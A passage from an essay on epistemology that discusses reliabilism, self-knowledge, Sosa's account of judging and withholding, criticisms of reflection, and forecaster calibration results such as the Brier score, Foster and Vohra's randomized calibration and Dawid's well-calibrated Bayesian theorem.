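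Alvin Goldman, the leading defender of reliabilism, agreed that such people seem to lack knowledge. One of his replies uses a "no undermining" requirement. As Alston describes it, a belief can lose its justification if the person is entitled to think that she shouldn't hold it. Goldman argued in 1986 that Norman is entitled to think this. Norman could reason that if he had a clairvoyant power, he would surely have found some sign of it by now, just as Reichgelt reasoned that he would know if he had an older brother. This reply lets reliabilists reach the same verdict as BonJour, but it makes justification depend partly on what Norman could work out about himself.

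Goldman later offered a psychological explanation, which Nagel (2012) examines in *Knowledge and Reliability*. On his account, people assess a belief by comparing the way it was formed with familiar examples of good thinking, such as seeing and remembering, and of bad thinking, such as wishful thinking. Clairvoyance resembles none of the good examples, so people withhold approval even when it is reliable in the story. Nagel points out that this would explain a blank reaction better than a negative one.

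Nagel's own reply uses a similar story by Keith Lehrer. A surgeon secretly implants a device in Mr Truetemp's head that measures the temperature and gives him accurate thoughts about it. The thoughts puzzle him slightly, but he accepts them without ever checking a thermometer. Nagel separates the thought that comes to mind from the decision to accept it. People usually check automatically where a thought has come from. Someone who is asked what she had for breakfast relies on how vivid the memory is and how easily it came. If the police were asking because of a fatal poisoning, she would check deliberately, for instance by reconstructing the morning. Deliberate checking is reliable only when a person has relevant reasons in mind. Truetemp has none but accepts the thoughts anyway, which is an unreliable way to think even though these thoughts are true. So a reliabilist can agree that he doesn't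 know the temperature.

This is harder to maintain because, in Lehrer's story, the device also causes Truetemp's acceptance. He may therefore be uncritical only about thoughts that are bound to be accurate, in which case the whole process is reliable. Nagel thinks people can imagine the case this way with some effort, but that they then judge it badly because the story has made them self-conscious, which distorts their view of unselfconscious thinking. Whether or not she is right, her account gives self-access a limited place within reliabilism. Someone who stops to examine a strange conviction needs reasons she is aware of, because the examination doesn't work without them.

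Other philosophers reject BonJour's verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a case by Amia Srinivasan in which Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent, has dinner at a friend's house. The friend's father is polite and generous, but she leaves convinced that he is racist, and can't recall anything he did to justify this. He *is* racist, and she has unconsciously picked up subtle cues. Srinivasan holds that Nour knows this and is justified in believing it, even though, like Norman, she can't explain her belief. Schwarz replies that a counterexample to one theory does little to support its rival, especially when the rival faces counterexamples too. The cases may also differ in a relevant way, since Nour has presumably spent years forming impressions of people and finding out whether they were right, while Norman has no such experience of clairvoyance.

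### The chick sexer

Expert chick sexers sort newly hatched chicks by sex. As philosophers tell it, they do this reliably but have no idea how, presumably by responding to cues they can't consciously identify. Some philosophers conclude from this example that people can know things without being justified or rational in believing them. If they are right, a reliabilist can accept that Norman's belief is irrational and still maintain that he knows where the President is.

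The working expert is a poor test case because she can cite a good ground for her belief, even though that ground didn't produce it. She knows that hatcheries keep employing her and that the chicks she calls male grow into cockerels. If asked how she knows that a chick is male, she can answer that she can't say what she sees but is nearly always right. She also meets Sellars's requirement, since she knows that her reports are reliable signs. A trainee who has started sorting correctly but hasn't yet learned her results is a better test case.

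| Who | Reliable? | Has reason to think so? | Can say what the belief is based on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alston's dog, expecting a walk | Yes | No | No |
| Norman | Yes | No | No |
| Trainee chick sexer | Yes | No | No |
| Expert chick sexer | Yes | Yes | No |
| David, with a sound register | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Many people are happy to say that the dog knows but reluctant to say that Norman does, though the two have identical rows. So they can't be reluctant simply because Norman has no reason to trust himself. They may be reluctant because Norman, unlike the dog, could have asked himself why he believed such a thing.

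### Critical reasoning and the awareness involved in judging

Tyler Burge's "Our Entitlement to Self-Knowledge" (1996) is about reasoners who can ask themselves this. In *critical reasoning*, a person reviews her own beliefs and reasons and changes her mind if they prove inadequate. Byrd, in *Why Critical Reasoning Might Not Require Self-knowledge*, quotes the passages that contain the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

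1. Reviewing one's own attitudes makes reasoning more rational, because it gives a person some rational control over it.
2. It couldn't do this if her judgements about her own attitudes weren't reasonable and normally true.
3. So critical reasoning requires self-knowledge.

Suppose David hears that the register is full of copying errors, and reviews what he believes about the Reed family. If he had taken the wedding date from the register but wrongly thought it came from a gravestone, he would keep the date, and the review would not have helped him.

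Byrd objects that people often feel in control of their reasoning while reasoning badly, as in politics, and that reflection improves reasoning only in some areas and for some people. The first objection doesn't apply to Burge if he means actual control. The second limits his conclusion, since his argument establishes self-knowledge only in the areas where reflection helps. Burge also accepts that animals and small children reason without reasoning critically, so he isn't describing a condition on all knowledge.

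Matthew Boyle thinks self-awareness is present before any review begins. In *Understanding Baseless Self-Knowledge*, Roessler illustrates Boyle's view with an expert on international affairs who says she believes that a third world war is coming. When asked how she knows she believes this, she explains that her judgements are usually good evidence of her beliefs. Boyle would ask to speak to "the believer herself, not just to her biographer". On his account, to judge is to answer a question, and anyone who answers a question is implicitly aware of the belief her answer expresses, even if she lacks the concept of belief. Reflection makes this awareness explicit. In an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, a man absorbed in counting his cigarettes can say at once what he is doing, though he wasn't thinking about himself.

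Roessler is sympathetic but sees a dilemma. If implicit awareness is knowledge *that* one believes something, it seems to require the concept of belief, but Boyle says it doesn't. If it isn't such knowledge, it looks like evidence from which people find out what they believe, which would make them biographers again. Roessler suggests giving up the claim that implicit awareness needs no concepts. He thinks mastering judgement may include understanding that judging lays one open to questions such as "How do you know?"

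This brings Boyle close to Brandom, but someone can understand the question without having an answer, as the trainee chick sexer does. Being aware of what one believes also isn't enough to make one aware of one's grounds for believing it. Boyle's account would need the further claim that people who answer a question are aware of why they give that answer.

### Being justified and showing that one is

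Alston's main reply to all such demands is that being justified is a state and justifying is an activity, and he thinks philosophers often confuse the two. *Concepts of Epistemic Justification* gives the example of someone who sees milk on the table. She is justified in believing that it is there, though she has done nothing to show that it is or that she is justified in thinking so. He sees a separate confusion between beliefs at different levels, such as the belief that there is milk on the table and the belief that one is *justified* in believing it. The demand to cite one's grounds is more plausible for the second belief.

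Alston doubts that it holds even there. People can be justified in thinking that a surface has a lot of dots without being able to say how many. Similarly, David might be justified in thinking that he learned the date from *some* good source, even though he has forgotten the register.

*Alston's "Epistemic Level Confusion" and Disguised Fideism* objects that rationalists who use this distinction to avoid the sceptic's challenge end up relying on faith in reason. These rationalists do leave the sceptic's request for a justification unanswered, but if Alston is right, that doesn't prove that anyone lacks knowledge.

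Alston still links justification partly to reflection. He thinks it would be very strange for someone to be justified in a belief but completely unable to find out what justified it. If beliefs about the stock market popped into a man's head from nowhere, they wouldn't be justified, even if they were always correct. Alston suggests that people have the concept of justification only because they challenge one another's beliefs and respond to those challenges. He later proposed that a justified belief is one that "could survive a critical reflection".

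Smithies revises this proposal so that it no longer requires the believer to have any ability. A belief is justified if it would survive reflection by an idealised counterpart of the believer, who has the same evidence and reflects perfectly. The dog's belief passes because an ideal reasoner who had seen the chain would also expect a walk. Norman's fails because an ideal reasoner with his evidence would find nothing to support it. This explains the different reactions to the two cases without requiring Norman or the dog to have self-access. Smithies concedes that the definition is partly circular, since ideal reflection is itself justified reflection. Ernest Sosa instead tries to accommodate both cases by recognising two grades of knowledge, while Kornblith argues that any duty to reflect leads to a regress.

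### Reasons that did not move anyone

Being able to cite grounds for a belief doesn't guarantee that the belief rests on them. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977), which Smithies describes, people chose between identical pairs of socks. They strongly favoured the pairs on the right without realising it, and explained their choices by differences in colour and texture that didn't exist. Psychologists call sincerely making up an explanation in this way *confabulation*. Kornblith concludes that asking people to introspect more carefully is useless in many such cases.

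The experiment is a problem for the claim that people are aware of why they give the answers they do. The philosopher C. I. Lewis, whom Alston quotes, held that a person whose judgement is challenged should be able to name a basis without which she would have judged differently or not at all. The sock choosers rightly fail this test. But someone who recognises a friend across a street by his walk, and thinks she recognised him by his coat, would also fail it, although she has excellent grounds for her belief.

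Smithies replies that reflection could still have helped the sock choosers by showing them that they had no reason to think the socks on the right were any different, even though it couldn't have revealed that the socks' position influenced them. He also cites evidence that giving reasons can improve thinking. In one study, people did better at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move discs between pegs, when they had to state a reason for each move. Burge's critical reasoner therefore needs less self-knowledge than his argument may suggest. She has to judge whether her reasons are good, and she can often do that without knowing which of them caused her belief.

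### What a listener gains by asking

A listener needs grounds more than a speaker does. Alston points out that when one person accepts a claim on another's word, she depends on his access to the fact, so she is justified in believing it only if she is justified in supposing that he is. David may know the date without being able to say how, but the historian who plans to print it has to distinguish him from Anna, who guessed the same year.

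If David names the register, the historian can read it. He may also know that the register is a faulty copy, in which case he can correct a mistake that David could never have found by introspection. If a second witness gives the same date and cites the same register, the historian knows that he has only one source. If someone later discredits the register, he will know which of his other dates to reconsider.

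Even a confabulated ground has some value, because a listener can treat it as an argument instead of a report on the speaker's mind. If someone praises the texture of the right-hand socks, the listener can feel both pairs to check. If the ground is true and supports the claim, she has a reason to accept the claim, whatever led the speaker to make it. But she has learned little about whether to trust the speaker's next answer. The same caution applies to reasons that language models give.

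When a speaker can't cite grounds for a claim, a track record can often serve instead. A hatchery owner who has checked how an expert sorted a few hundred chicks by sex has good reason to trust her on the rest, though neither of them can say which features she relies on. Because they don't know the features, they also can't tell in advance whether her skill will carry over to a new breed.

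## Whether judging requires assessing one's own competence

When an expert at sexing chicks of one breed is handed a chick of another, she can call it male or female, or decline to say. If she calls it correctly without considering whether her skill extends to the new breed, she has taken a risk without noticing it. The epistemologist Ernest Sosa thinks that weighing such risks is part of judging. If he is right, anyone who judges needs some view of their own competence, and the argument for self-access no longer depends on what "registering" means.

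### From archery to belief

Sosa treats a judgement as a performance with an aim, like an archer's shot. A shot is *accurate* if it hits the target and *adroit* if it shows skill. It can be both and still succeed by luck, as when one gust of wind blows a well-aimed arrow off course and another blows it back. A shot is *apt* if it is accurate because it is adroit.

A hunter also has to choose her shots. Suppose that Diana, Sosa's huntress, hits a deer without having checked the wind, the light or the distance, all of which happen to be favourable. The shot is apt because her skill explains the hit, but she was lucky that the conditions suited her skill. The shot would be better if she had competently judged it worth taking, and it would be *fully apt* if that assessment had guided her to success.

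In *Knowledge, Reflection, and Action*, Sosa (2015) divides what a person has to assess into skill, shape and situation. David needs to be good at reading old handwriting, awake and sober when he opens the register, and in enough light to see the page. The table shows how the archery terms apply to his belief.

| Status | Diana's shot | David's belief that Reed married in 1742 |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | It hits the deer | Reed did marry in 1742 |
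| Adroit | It shows her skill | It shows his skill at reading registers |
| Apt: *animal knowledge* | It hits because of her skill | It is true because of his skill |
| Apt, with an apt assessment: *reflective knowledge* | She also competently judges that the shot is within her powers | He also competently believes that his reading is apt |
| Fully apt: "knowing full well" | That assessment guides her shot | That assessment guides him in settling on 1742 |

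*Permissible Suspension and Evidence Resistance* (Simion 2024) explains why the last two rows differ. David might assess his reading competently but settle on 1742 out of habit, in which case the assessment doesn't influence his answer.

Sosa builds this into his definition of judgement. To *affirm* something is to say it, aloud or silently. To *judge* that Reed married in 1742 is to affirm it in an attempt to answer the question both correctly and aptly. Diana can simply try to hit the deer, but on this model someone who judges must try to be right through her own competence. Her judgement is fully apt if she also achieves that aim through competence.

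The assessment can be quick and unconscious. Sosa compares it to the intentions of a driver who is deep in conversation and brakes at a red light without noticing. He also accepts that in everyday life people rely on animal knowledge, trusting their memories and one another without reflection. But in law courts, laboratories and doctors' surgeries, people have to weigh whether to affirm an answer, deny it or withhold judgement.

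### The patient who thinks she is guessing

In one of Sosa's cases, an optometrist asks a patient to read letters further and further down a chart. Near the bottom the letters blur, and the patient thinks she is only guessing, but she keeps naming them correctly because her eyes are still picking up their shapes.

On Sosa's model, the patient's answers are apt, so she has a kind of animal knowledge of the letters. But she isn't judging, because she doesn't regard her answers as the product of a competence. Someone who thinks knowledge requires belief could also deny that she knows the letters, since it isn't clear that she believes the letter is an E when she says "E". She resembles the history examinee who gets the answers right but thinks he is guessing.

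Whatever we call her state, she can't make much use of it. The optometrist can learn how well she sees from her answers. But if the same blurred print gave the dose on a medicine bottle, she would sensibly get her glasses, even though her guess would have been right.

Sosa thinks that people with good first-order competence, especially in memory, often assess that competence poorly. Suppose someone mistreats a child at noon on a certain date, and the child remembers it superbly for years. As an adult, she learns that memories of this kind are much less reliable than people suppose. Her own memory is as good as ever, so she still has high-quality animal knowledge, but she now has less reason to endorse it. Sosa holds that when such a belief comes under scrutiny, a rational person must go by the reasons she has at the time, even if they are a worse guide than her memory. A drawback of self-assessment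 is therefore that a judge who is better at remembering than at assessing her memory will sometimes give up a true belief because she has examined it.

### Withholding as a performance

Archers can also decline to shoot. While Raleigh takes withholding to include a belief, Sosa takes it to be an intention, and he uses it to argue that judging is partly about oneself:

1. To withhold is intentionally to neither affirm nor deny an answer.
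2. That intention is about one's own affirming and denying, so it is second-order.
3. To withhold *well*, one must respond to the risk of being wrong, which takes an assessment of one's skill, shape and situation.
4. Affirming is an alternative to withholding, so affirming well takes the same assessment.

Step 2 establishes only an intention to give no answer, which is about oneself but isn't a view of how much one knows. That view has to come from step 3, which Sosa supports by pointing out that someone who gives no answer because she is oblivious to the risks isn't withholding properly. This is plausible, but a person might be aware of a risk without forming any opinion about her competence.

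Sosa argues that withholding can succeed or fail, even though it seems to be a refusal to attempt anything, because an inquirer has the further aim of affirming an answer *if and only if* she would do so aptly. She can miss this aim by affirming when she isn't competent to answer, or by withholding when she is. Sosa's huntress Diana can likewise go wrong by taking a reckless shot or by passing up an easy one. The aim applies only to people who have taken up the question. Sosa compares those who never take it up to a tennis player who walks off court because she feels a heart attack coming on, a decision that may be wise but doesn't count as playing well or badly.

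Bernecker and Rosa (2025), in *On the accuracy and aptness of suspension*, test this account on familiar problem cases and argue that it makes accurate and apt withholding both too easy and too hard. Two cases show how an account like Sosa's could face both objections. Norman, BonJour's clairvoyant, would have affirmed aptly that the President is in New York if his power counts as a competence. If he cautiously withholds because he has no evidence that he has such a power, he misses Sosa's aim, although he seems to have done nothing wrong. A brain in a vat, fed false experiences by a computer, could affirm nothing aptly about its surroundings. It would therefore meet the aim whenever it withheld on such a question, even if it decided by coin toss. Sosa could answer that withholding by coin toss is accurate but not apt, since no competence explains it. That reply doesn't resolve Norman's case,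 because his caution looks competent but misses the aim.

Simion gives a more everyday example of someone withholding judgement too readily. Gabriel, a scientist, has run two experiments. One strongly supports his hypothesis and the other strongly opposes it, so he withholds judgement. His colleague Dana then finds a serious flaw in the opposing experiment and tells him, but he is a sexist who doesn't believe what women say, so he continues to withhold. Sosa holds that withholding is proper if it rests on lacking the competence to answer aptly. Gabriel lacks that competence, but only because of his prejudice.

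Sosa could say that by hearing Dana, Gabriel has already begun to inquire into whether the experiment is flawed, and that he does so badly. Simion then changes the story so that Gabriel stops listening whenever a woman speaks. Sosa could still call him negligent, but calling him negligent implies that he should have inquired, and the account has to explain why.

Other critics reject the comparison with archery. People assess a shot by whether it hits its target, and a loaf by how it turns out, so the standard is a result distinct from the activity. Chrisman and Hubbs (2025), in *Epistemic normativity as autotelic*, argue that the standard for judging and withholding lies instead in a conception of the activity itself.

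### Whether a judge could aim only at being right

*A Simpler Model of Judgment* challenges Sosa's definition more directly. It accepts that judgements are performances, but says that to judge is to affirm something in an attempt to answer a question correctly, and that aptness is not part of the attempt. This definition requires a judge to have only the concept of a correct answer, whereas Sosa's requires the concept of aptness, which few people outside philosophy have. The paper examines three arguments for accepting Sosa's more demanding definition.

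Barney is driving through a district full of fake barns and happens to look at the only real one. He thinks it is a barn and is right, but he could easily have been wrong. In 2015, Sosa held that Barney's judgement is apt but not fully apt, because Barney doesn't know that he would be right in these conditions. This seemed to show that a good judgement must be guided by a view of one's own competence. But by 2021 Sosa had decided that performers may take many background conditions for granted, and that Barney can therefore know full well that he is looking at a barn. Sosa called what Barney lacks *secure* knowledge. A person has it only if she is safe from losing her competence while remaining disposed to answer. Whether she is safe depends on her circumstances, so someone who aimed only at being right could have secure knowledge too.

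Sosa also notes that people criticise performers for choosing badly. A police chief may fault a detective for naming the murderer too soon, even if he named the right man. *A Simpler Model of Judgment* replies that deciding whether to try is separate from trying. A footballer may consider whether to shoot and then think only about the goal. Many judgements also involve no choice, since people often have an answer before they could have considered whether to give one.

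A third consideration about luck is that a careful judge must be guided by whether her evidence is strong enough and whether it is all the evidence she has. Sosa thinks this involves thinking about herself. The paper replies that asking whether evidence supports an answer means thinking about the evidence and the answer, not about one's own answering. This is convincing for the strength of the evidence but less so for its completeness, because a detective who wonders whether she has overlooked something is thinking about her own search.

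A game-show contestant who picks an answer at random is trying to be right, so the simpler definition seems to count her as judging. Sosa's definition apparently excludes her because she isn't trying to be right through competence. But an eye-test patient who guesses still does her best to make out the letters, and a scientist making an educated guess relies on what she has learned. Sosa concedes that such guessers aim at some degree of aptness, so he adds that a judge must be confident both in her answer and in how she reached it.

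The paper objects that confidence is separate from the aim at aptness. If confidence is what distinguishes judging from guessing, either definition could include it, and the aim at aptness adds nothing to the distinction. Sosa could reply that a judge needs confidence in her *method*, which fits his model better. But it is hard to imagine someone being sure that the letter is an E while actively doubting that she can see it, so confidence in the answer, which the eye-test patient also lacks, may be enough.

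If judging and withholding share one aim, and withholding is right when an affirmation would not be apt, then that aim must refer to aptness. *A Simpler Model of Judgment* avoids this conclusion by assessing the method a person uses. Suppose you want to know whether there is traffic on the bridge, and your method is to ask your neighbour and withhold if she seems hesitant. If she usually hesitates only when she is unsure, the method is good, and so is the withholding it leads to. But if she hesitates because she is shy, the method will make you miss many correct answers, and withholding is a fault. When the method is bad throughout, neither answering nor withholding is appropriate.

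On this proposal, the critic assessing the method has to think about competence, but the person using it need only think about traffic. Ben falls silent when no date comes to mind. If he is trying to give the right date, and dates come to mind only when he has learned them, his method is good and his silence is good withholding, even if he has never thought about his memory. The proposal has more trouble with individual cases. Your neighbour's hesitation may be a good sign in general, but today you can see that she has lost her voice. A defender would have to say that a better method takes a lost voice into account, and could go on refining the method until it fitted every case.

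### Sensitivity to risk without beliefs about oneself

Henderson and Horgan (2013), in *Risk sensitive animal knowledge*, agree with Sosa that a knower must respond to the risk of error, but they deny that this requires a belief about one's own competence. An experienced hunter may hold back from a shot because of the wind or a half-hidden target without forming any opinion about her chances. She may have in mind only a large deer in a clearing and the wind in her face. Training has made her quick to notice trouble, and when there is none, she represents nothing about it.

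Their main example from ordinary knowledge is a biologist who identifies birds at a glance and has learned which species live in which kinds of forest. In an Appalachian cove forest, she sees something move in a tree and is inclined to call it a pine grosbeak, but she feels resistance because the species would be very unusual there. When another bird looks like a summer tanager, she feels no such resistance and accepts the identification. Her beliefs are sensitive to risk although she has no opinion about whether they are apt.

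People can acquire this sensitivity without having it explained. Henderson and Horgan imagine a child who learns to identify plants from slightly older children, who scoff when she is wrong and nod when she is right. She learns to allow for poor light, overhanging leaves and the time of year, though she couldn't list these factors. They say the same about theoretical reasoning. A geologist may infer that the earth's crust consists of moving segments because this explains the data better than any rival, without ever considering how risky that form of inference is.

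Henderson and Horgan also think that a belief formed without any sensitivity to signs of error isn't knowledge of any kind. If so, Sosa's two grades of knowledge are really one. Animal knowledge already requires a response to risk, and a further belief about one's competence adds knowledge of something else, namely that one's belief is apt. Sosa defends the lower grade with the case of a colour inspector. Once a month, guards bring the inspector blindfolded into a factory compound surrounded by white surfaces lit to look red. Inside, he sees a surface that really is red. Sosa uses the case to separate the inspector's skill at telling colours from the question of which other surfaces he might easily have seen. Henderson and Horgan reply that one kind of knowledge is enough if context settles which risks matter. In this case, they say, the white surfaces outside don't matter because the guards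 would never let him look at them.

On their account, the eye-test patient is sensitive to risk, because she feels more and more that she is guessing as the letters shrink. But she overestimates the risk, and she goes on answering only because the optometrist has asked her to.

The biologist matters more than the patient to the argument for self-access. She registers whether her position is good enough, in the sense that makes premise 2 plausible, without representing her own knowledge, so premise 3 is false of her. But in a northern forest where pine grosbeaks are common, the same resistance would make her withhold judgement unnecessarily. If she knew that her doubts came from what she had learned about Appalachian forests, she could set them aside at once. Otherwise she would have to retrain by trial and error. Henderson and Horgan accept that higher-order knowledge can strengthen what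 a person knows, and this seems to be one way it does so.

### Kornblith's objections to reflection

Sosa and his critics mostly assume that assessing one's own beliefs does at least some good. Hilary Kornblith doubts this for two reasons, the first of which is a regress. If a belief isn't good enough until the person who holds it has reflected on it and approved it, the same applies to her approval, which is itself a belief she hasn't yet reflected on. She then has to examine her approval, then her approval of the approval, and so on forever. If she may instead stop somewhere and trust a belief she hasn't examined, it is unclear why she couldn't have trusted the original one.

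*A Simpler Model of Judgment* raises a similar difficulty for Sosa. If an attempt is competent only when guided from the level above, that guidance must itself be guided, and so on. Sosa has replied in conversation that the demands on a judge must be reasonable, which stops the regress early. The paper answers that, by that standard, requiring every judge to have the concept of aptness is already too much.

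Smithies avoids the regress by requiring only that a belief *would* survive ideal reflection, not that anyone carry out the reflection. But meeting this condition doesn't require a judge to assess herself, since the dog's expectation of a walk meets it. According to Ambardekar's *On the Epistemic Value of Reflection* (2024), Smithies instead thinks the capacity to reflect makes people responsible for their beliefs and so open to criticism for them. He also thinks beliefs that withstand reflection are more likely to be true.

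Kornblith's other objection is that, in practice, people who reflect on their beliefs often approve mistaken ones. Ambardekar finds two arguments here. One is that people can't tell what their beliefs are based on. In a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, people who were struggling with a problem solved it after a hint, but said that the solution had just dawned on them. People who are so wrong about the sources of their beliefs seem poorly equipped to correct those beliefs.

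Ambardekar replies that correcting a belief doesn't require knowing where it came from. A detective might believe that the butler is the murderer because of a racial prejudice he would never detect by introspection. If he asks himself why he believes it, he will make up a respectable answer and keep believing it. But if he asks whether the butler *did* it, and goes through the evidence afresh, he may notice that the butler's employer planted some of it. He then identifies the right culprit without learning why he suspected the butler. Smithies says much the same about the people who chose between identical socks.

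The other argument is that the detective probably won't notice. People remember evidence for what they already believe better than evidence against it, and they accept new supporting evidence easily but look for faults in opposing evidence. Kornblith concludes that reflection is often little more than "self-congratulation", which leaves people with the same mistakes and more confidence in them. It seems irrational to believe something while believing that one has no good evidence for it, so someone who wants to keep a belief also has a motive to judge her evidence good.

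Ambardekar accepts all of this, for the sake of argument, about people who reflect alone, but denies that it holds when they reflect together. People often disagree with one another but rarely with themselves, and an objection is harder to ignore when someone else raises it. No rule of rationality requires two people to agree, so the second person need not find the first one's evidence good. Ambardekar claims only that reflecting with others can do better under suitable conditions, not that it is reliable overall. Presumably one such condition is that somebody disagrees, since a group of detectives who share the same prejudice may approve of one another's reasoning.

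Much of the reflection that Ambardekar defends isn't about oneself. For example, he counts a juror as reflecting when she asks whether the evidence supports a guilty verdict. She can answer most of the other jurors' objections by going back to what the witnesses said. But if one of them objects that she was asleep while the second witness was speaking, she has to consider her own condition that afternoon, because going over the testimony she remembers can't answer the objection.

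## Calibrated confidence with and without self-access

A juror who may have slept through part of the evidence can keep her verdict but hold it with less confidence. How much less depends on how often people who missed that much evidence get the verdict wrong. A reasoner can match its confidence to its success rate without representing what it knows, and even without knowing anything about the subject, so good calibration doesn't show that a reasoner has self-access.

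### Calibration and discrimination in numbers

Suppose Edith and Frank answer the same 100 questions about parish history and say how confident they are in each answer. Both get 70 right. Edith says "70%" every time. Frank says "90%" on fifty questions, of which he gets 45 right, and "50%" on the other fifty, of which he gets 25 right.

For each level of confidence *x* that a person uses, let *n*(*x*) be the number of answers she gives at that level and *f*(*x*) the fraction of them that are right. She is perfectly calibrated if *f*(*x*) = *x* at every level. Edith and Frank are both perfectly calibrated, but Frank's confidence levels are more useful. A historian with time to check only fifty answers could check the ones Frank doubts and find 25 of his 30 mistakes. Edith's confidence levels don't show which of her answers are more likely to be wrong, so checking fifty of them would find about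 15 mistakes.

The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts, captures this difference. It is the average of the squared gaps between the stated confidence in each answer and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better.

- Edith: 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21.
- Frank: on the "90%" answers, 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. On the "50%" answers, 0.5² = 0.25. The average is 0.17.

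Someone who said "50%" to everything would receive a penalty of 0.25. If a person's real confidence is *q* and she states *x*, she should expect a penalty of (*x* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). This is smallest when *x* = *q*, so exaggeration and false modesty both raise the expected penalty.

Foster and Hart, in *Calibeating*, use the fact that the Brier score is the sum of two parts. With *N* answers in all:

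Brier score = Σ (*n*(*x*)/*N*)(*f*(*x*) − *x*)² + Σ (*n*(*x*)/*N*) *f*(*x*)(1 − *f*(*x*))

The left-hand sum is the *calibration score*, which is zero for anyone perfectly calibrated. The right-hand sum is the *refinement score*, which is low when the answers a person gives at each level of confidence are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. Suppose Greta gives the same answers as Frank but says "100%" where he says "90%", and "60%" where he says "50%".

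| Responder | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edith | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Frank | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Greta | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

Greta is overconfident at both levels, but she beats Edith because she sorts her answers as well as Frank does. Unlike discrimination, refinement ignores direction. A person who said "0%" for every right answer and "100%" for every wrong one would have a perfect refinement score, since a listener who knew her habit could tell which answers to believe.

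Edith's calibration requires very little of her. Anyone who had marked her earlier tests could print "70%" on her answer sheet in advance. Frank needs more to produce his numbers, but not necessarily self-access. Perhaps fifty of the questions were about marriages, which he has studied, and fifty about burials, which he hasn't. A friend who knew his usual results on each topic could have written the same numbers beside his answers without consulting him.

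The friend would fail if all 100 questions were about marriages and nothing in them showed which dates Frank had learned. Frank's confidence would then have to depend on something in him, such as how quickly each date came to mind. But speed of recall could raise or lower his confidence directly, much as dates come to Ben's mind only when he has learned them. Such discrimination requires an internal state that varies with how likely the answer is to be right, but it doesn't require Frank to have any opinion about his memory.

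### Calibration without knowledge of the subject

Unlike Edith, weather forecasters learn each day whether they were right. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) examine whether this feedback can help a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather, even if the weather follows no pattern. They treat the problem as a game in which Nature picks a sequence of events and the forecaster picks a method. Nature can always defeat a method that involves no chance. It can make rain fall whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep every other day dry, so the forecasts never match how often it rains.

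Foster and Vohra prove that, by randomising, a forecaster can bring its stated probabilities arbitrarily close to the actual frequencies on any sequence of outcomes. This holds even if an adversary who knows the method chooses the outcomes, as long as the adversary can't predict the forecaster's random choices. A simple procedure of this kind uses only the forecasts 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%, and records how often rain has followed each one.

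1. If some forecast's tally is within 5 percentage points of the forecast, or if the procedure has never used that forecast, it announces that one.
2. Otherwise every tally is off. Rain can't have followed the 5% forecast less than 0% of the time, so that tally must be too wet. The 95% tally must likewise be too dry.
3. So somewhere on the way up, a forecast that has been too wet sits just below one that has been too dry. For example, rain may have followed the 35% forecast more than 40% of the time, and the 45% forecast less than 40% of the time.
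4. The procedure picks one of these two at random, favouring whichever has the smaller accumulated error.

If it rains, announcing 45% improves a tally and announcing 35% worsens one. If it stays dry, the reverse is true. Choosing between the two forecasts at random, with the right odds, makes the expected gains and losses balance whether or not it rains. The accumulated errors then grow much more slowly than the number of days, so the error per day shrinks until every regularly used forecast is within about 5 points of the frequency of rain on the days it was announced. Using finer steps between forecasts reduces the remaining error.

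The procedure makes its forecasts without observing the sky. It keeps a record of them, which could generously be called a kind of self-access, but it has no knowledge about rain to record. Socrates argued in the *Charmides* that knowledge of knowledge alone could not distinguish a doctor from an impostor. Similarly, a test of calibration alone can't distinguish a meteorologist from this procedure. Stricter tests of this kind may not help. Vovk represents a statistical test as a sceptic who bets against the forecasts, and the forecaster passes if the sceptic doesn't become infinitely rich. A randomising forecaster can pass any such test.

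Foster and Hart conclude that anyone looking for expertise should use the Brier score, since forecasters can always make their calibration scores as small as they like. They also show that someone else can repair a forecaster's calibration without losing the forecaster's expertise, by a method they call "calibeating". In Greta's case, a clerk who learned the results as they came in could replace each "100%" with the proportion of her "100%" answers that had been right so far. After enough questions, the clerk would write roughly 90% each time, and Greta's score would approach Frank's. Edith's answers contain nothing the clerk could use to improve them in this way. Foster and Hart's result suggests that a reasoner needs its own view of its reliability least for calibration, because a bystander can supply calibration but can't easily supply the sorting.

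### Why a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

A forecaster can't always find out whether she is calibrated by asking herself how likely it is, because a large class of forecasters would all give the same answer, whatever their records. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid considered forecasters who are *coherent*, meaning that their probabilities obey the laws of probability, so they never accept as fair a set of bets that is certain to lose. Each day such a forecaster gives a probability of rain for the next day, learns what happened, and takes it into account.

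Dawid proved a theorem in 1982 about any selection of days that goes on for ever, as long as the choice of each day relies only on what the forecaster knew the day before. The forecaster must be certain that, over the selected days, the proportion with rain and her average forecast will come together in the long run. If the selection consists of the days on which she said about 30%, she must be certain that rain will eventually fall on about 30% of them. The proof has three main steps:

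1. The error on any day is the result (1 for rain, 0 for none) minus the forecast. Her forecast is her expectation of the result, so she expects an error of zero.
2. Her past errors are among the things she already knows when she makes the forecast. They therefore can't lead her to expect the next error to be in one direction rather than the other.
3. In a long series of limited errors, each with an expected value of zero given all the earlier ones, the average error approaches zero with probability 1.

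This argument does not depend on the actual weather. In a comment published with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane describes someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. Her beliefs are coherent, and she is certain that she is calibrated, but her forecasts will probably fail within days.

Even a long record of mistakes gives a coherent forecaster no reason, by her own probabilities, to correct her figures. Suppose that each day she announces a temperature that she thinks the next day's maximum is as likely to exceed as to fall below. After many days, the maximum has exceeded her figure 80% of the time. Anyone else would conclude that her figures are too low. But by her own probabilities, whether the maximum exceeded her figure was like an independent toss of a fair coin each day, so the record is an extraordinary coincidence that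 has no bearing on whether tomorrow's maximum will exceed her next figure. That figure already takes the whole record into account. If she raises it further because her past figures were too low, she departs from her own probabilities and is incoherent.

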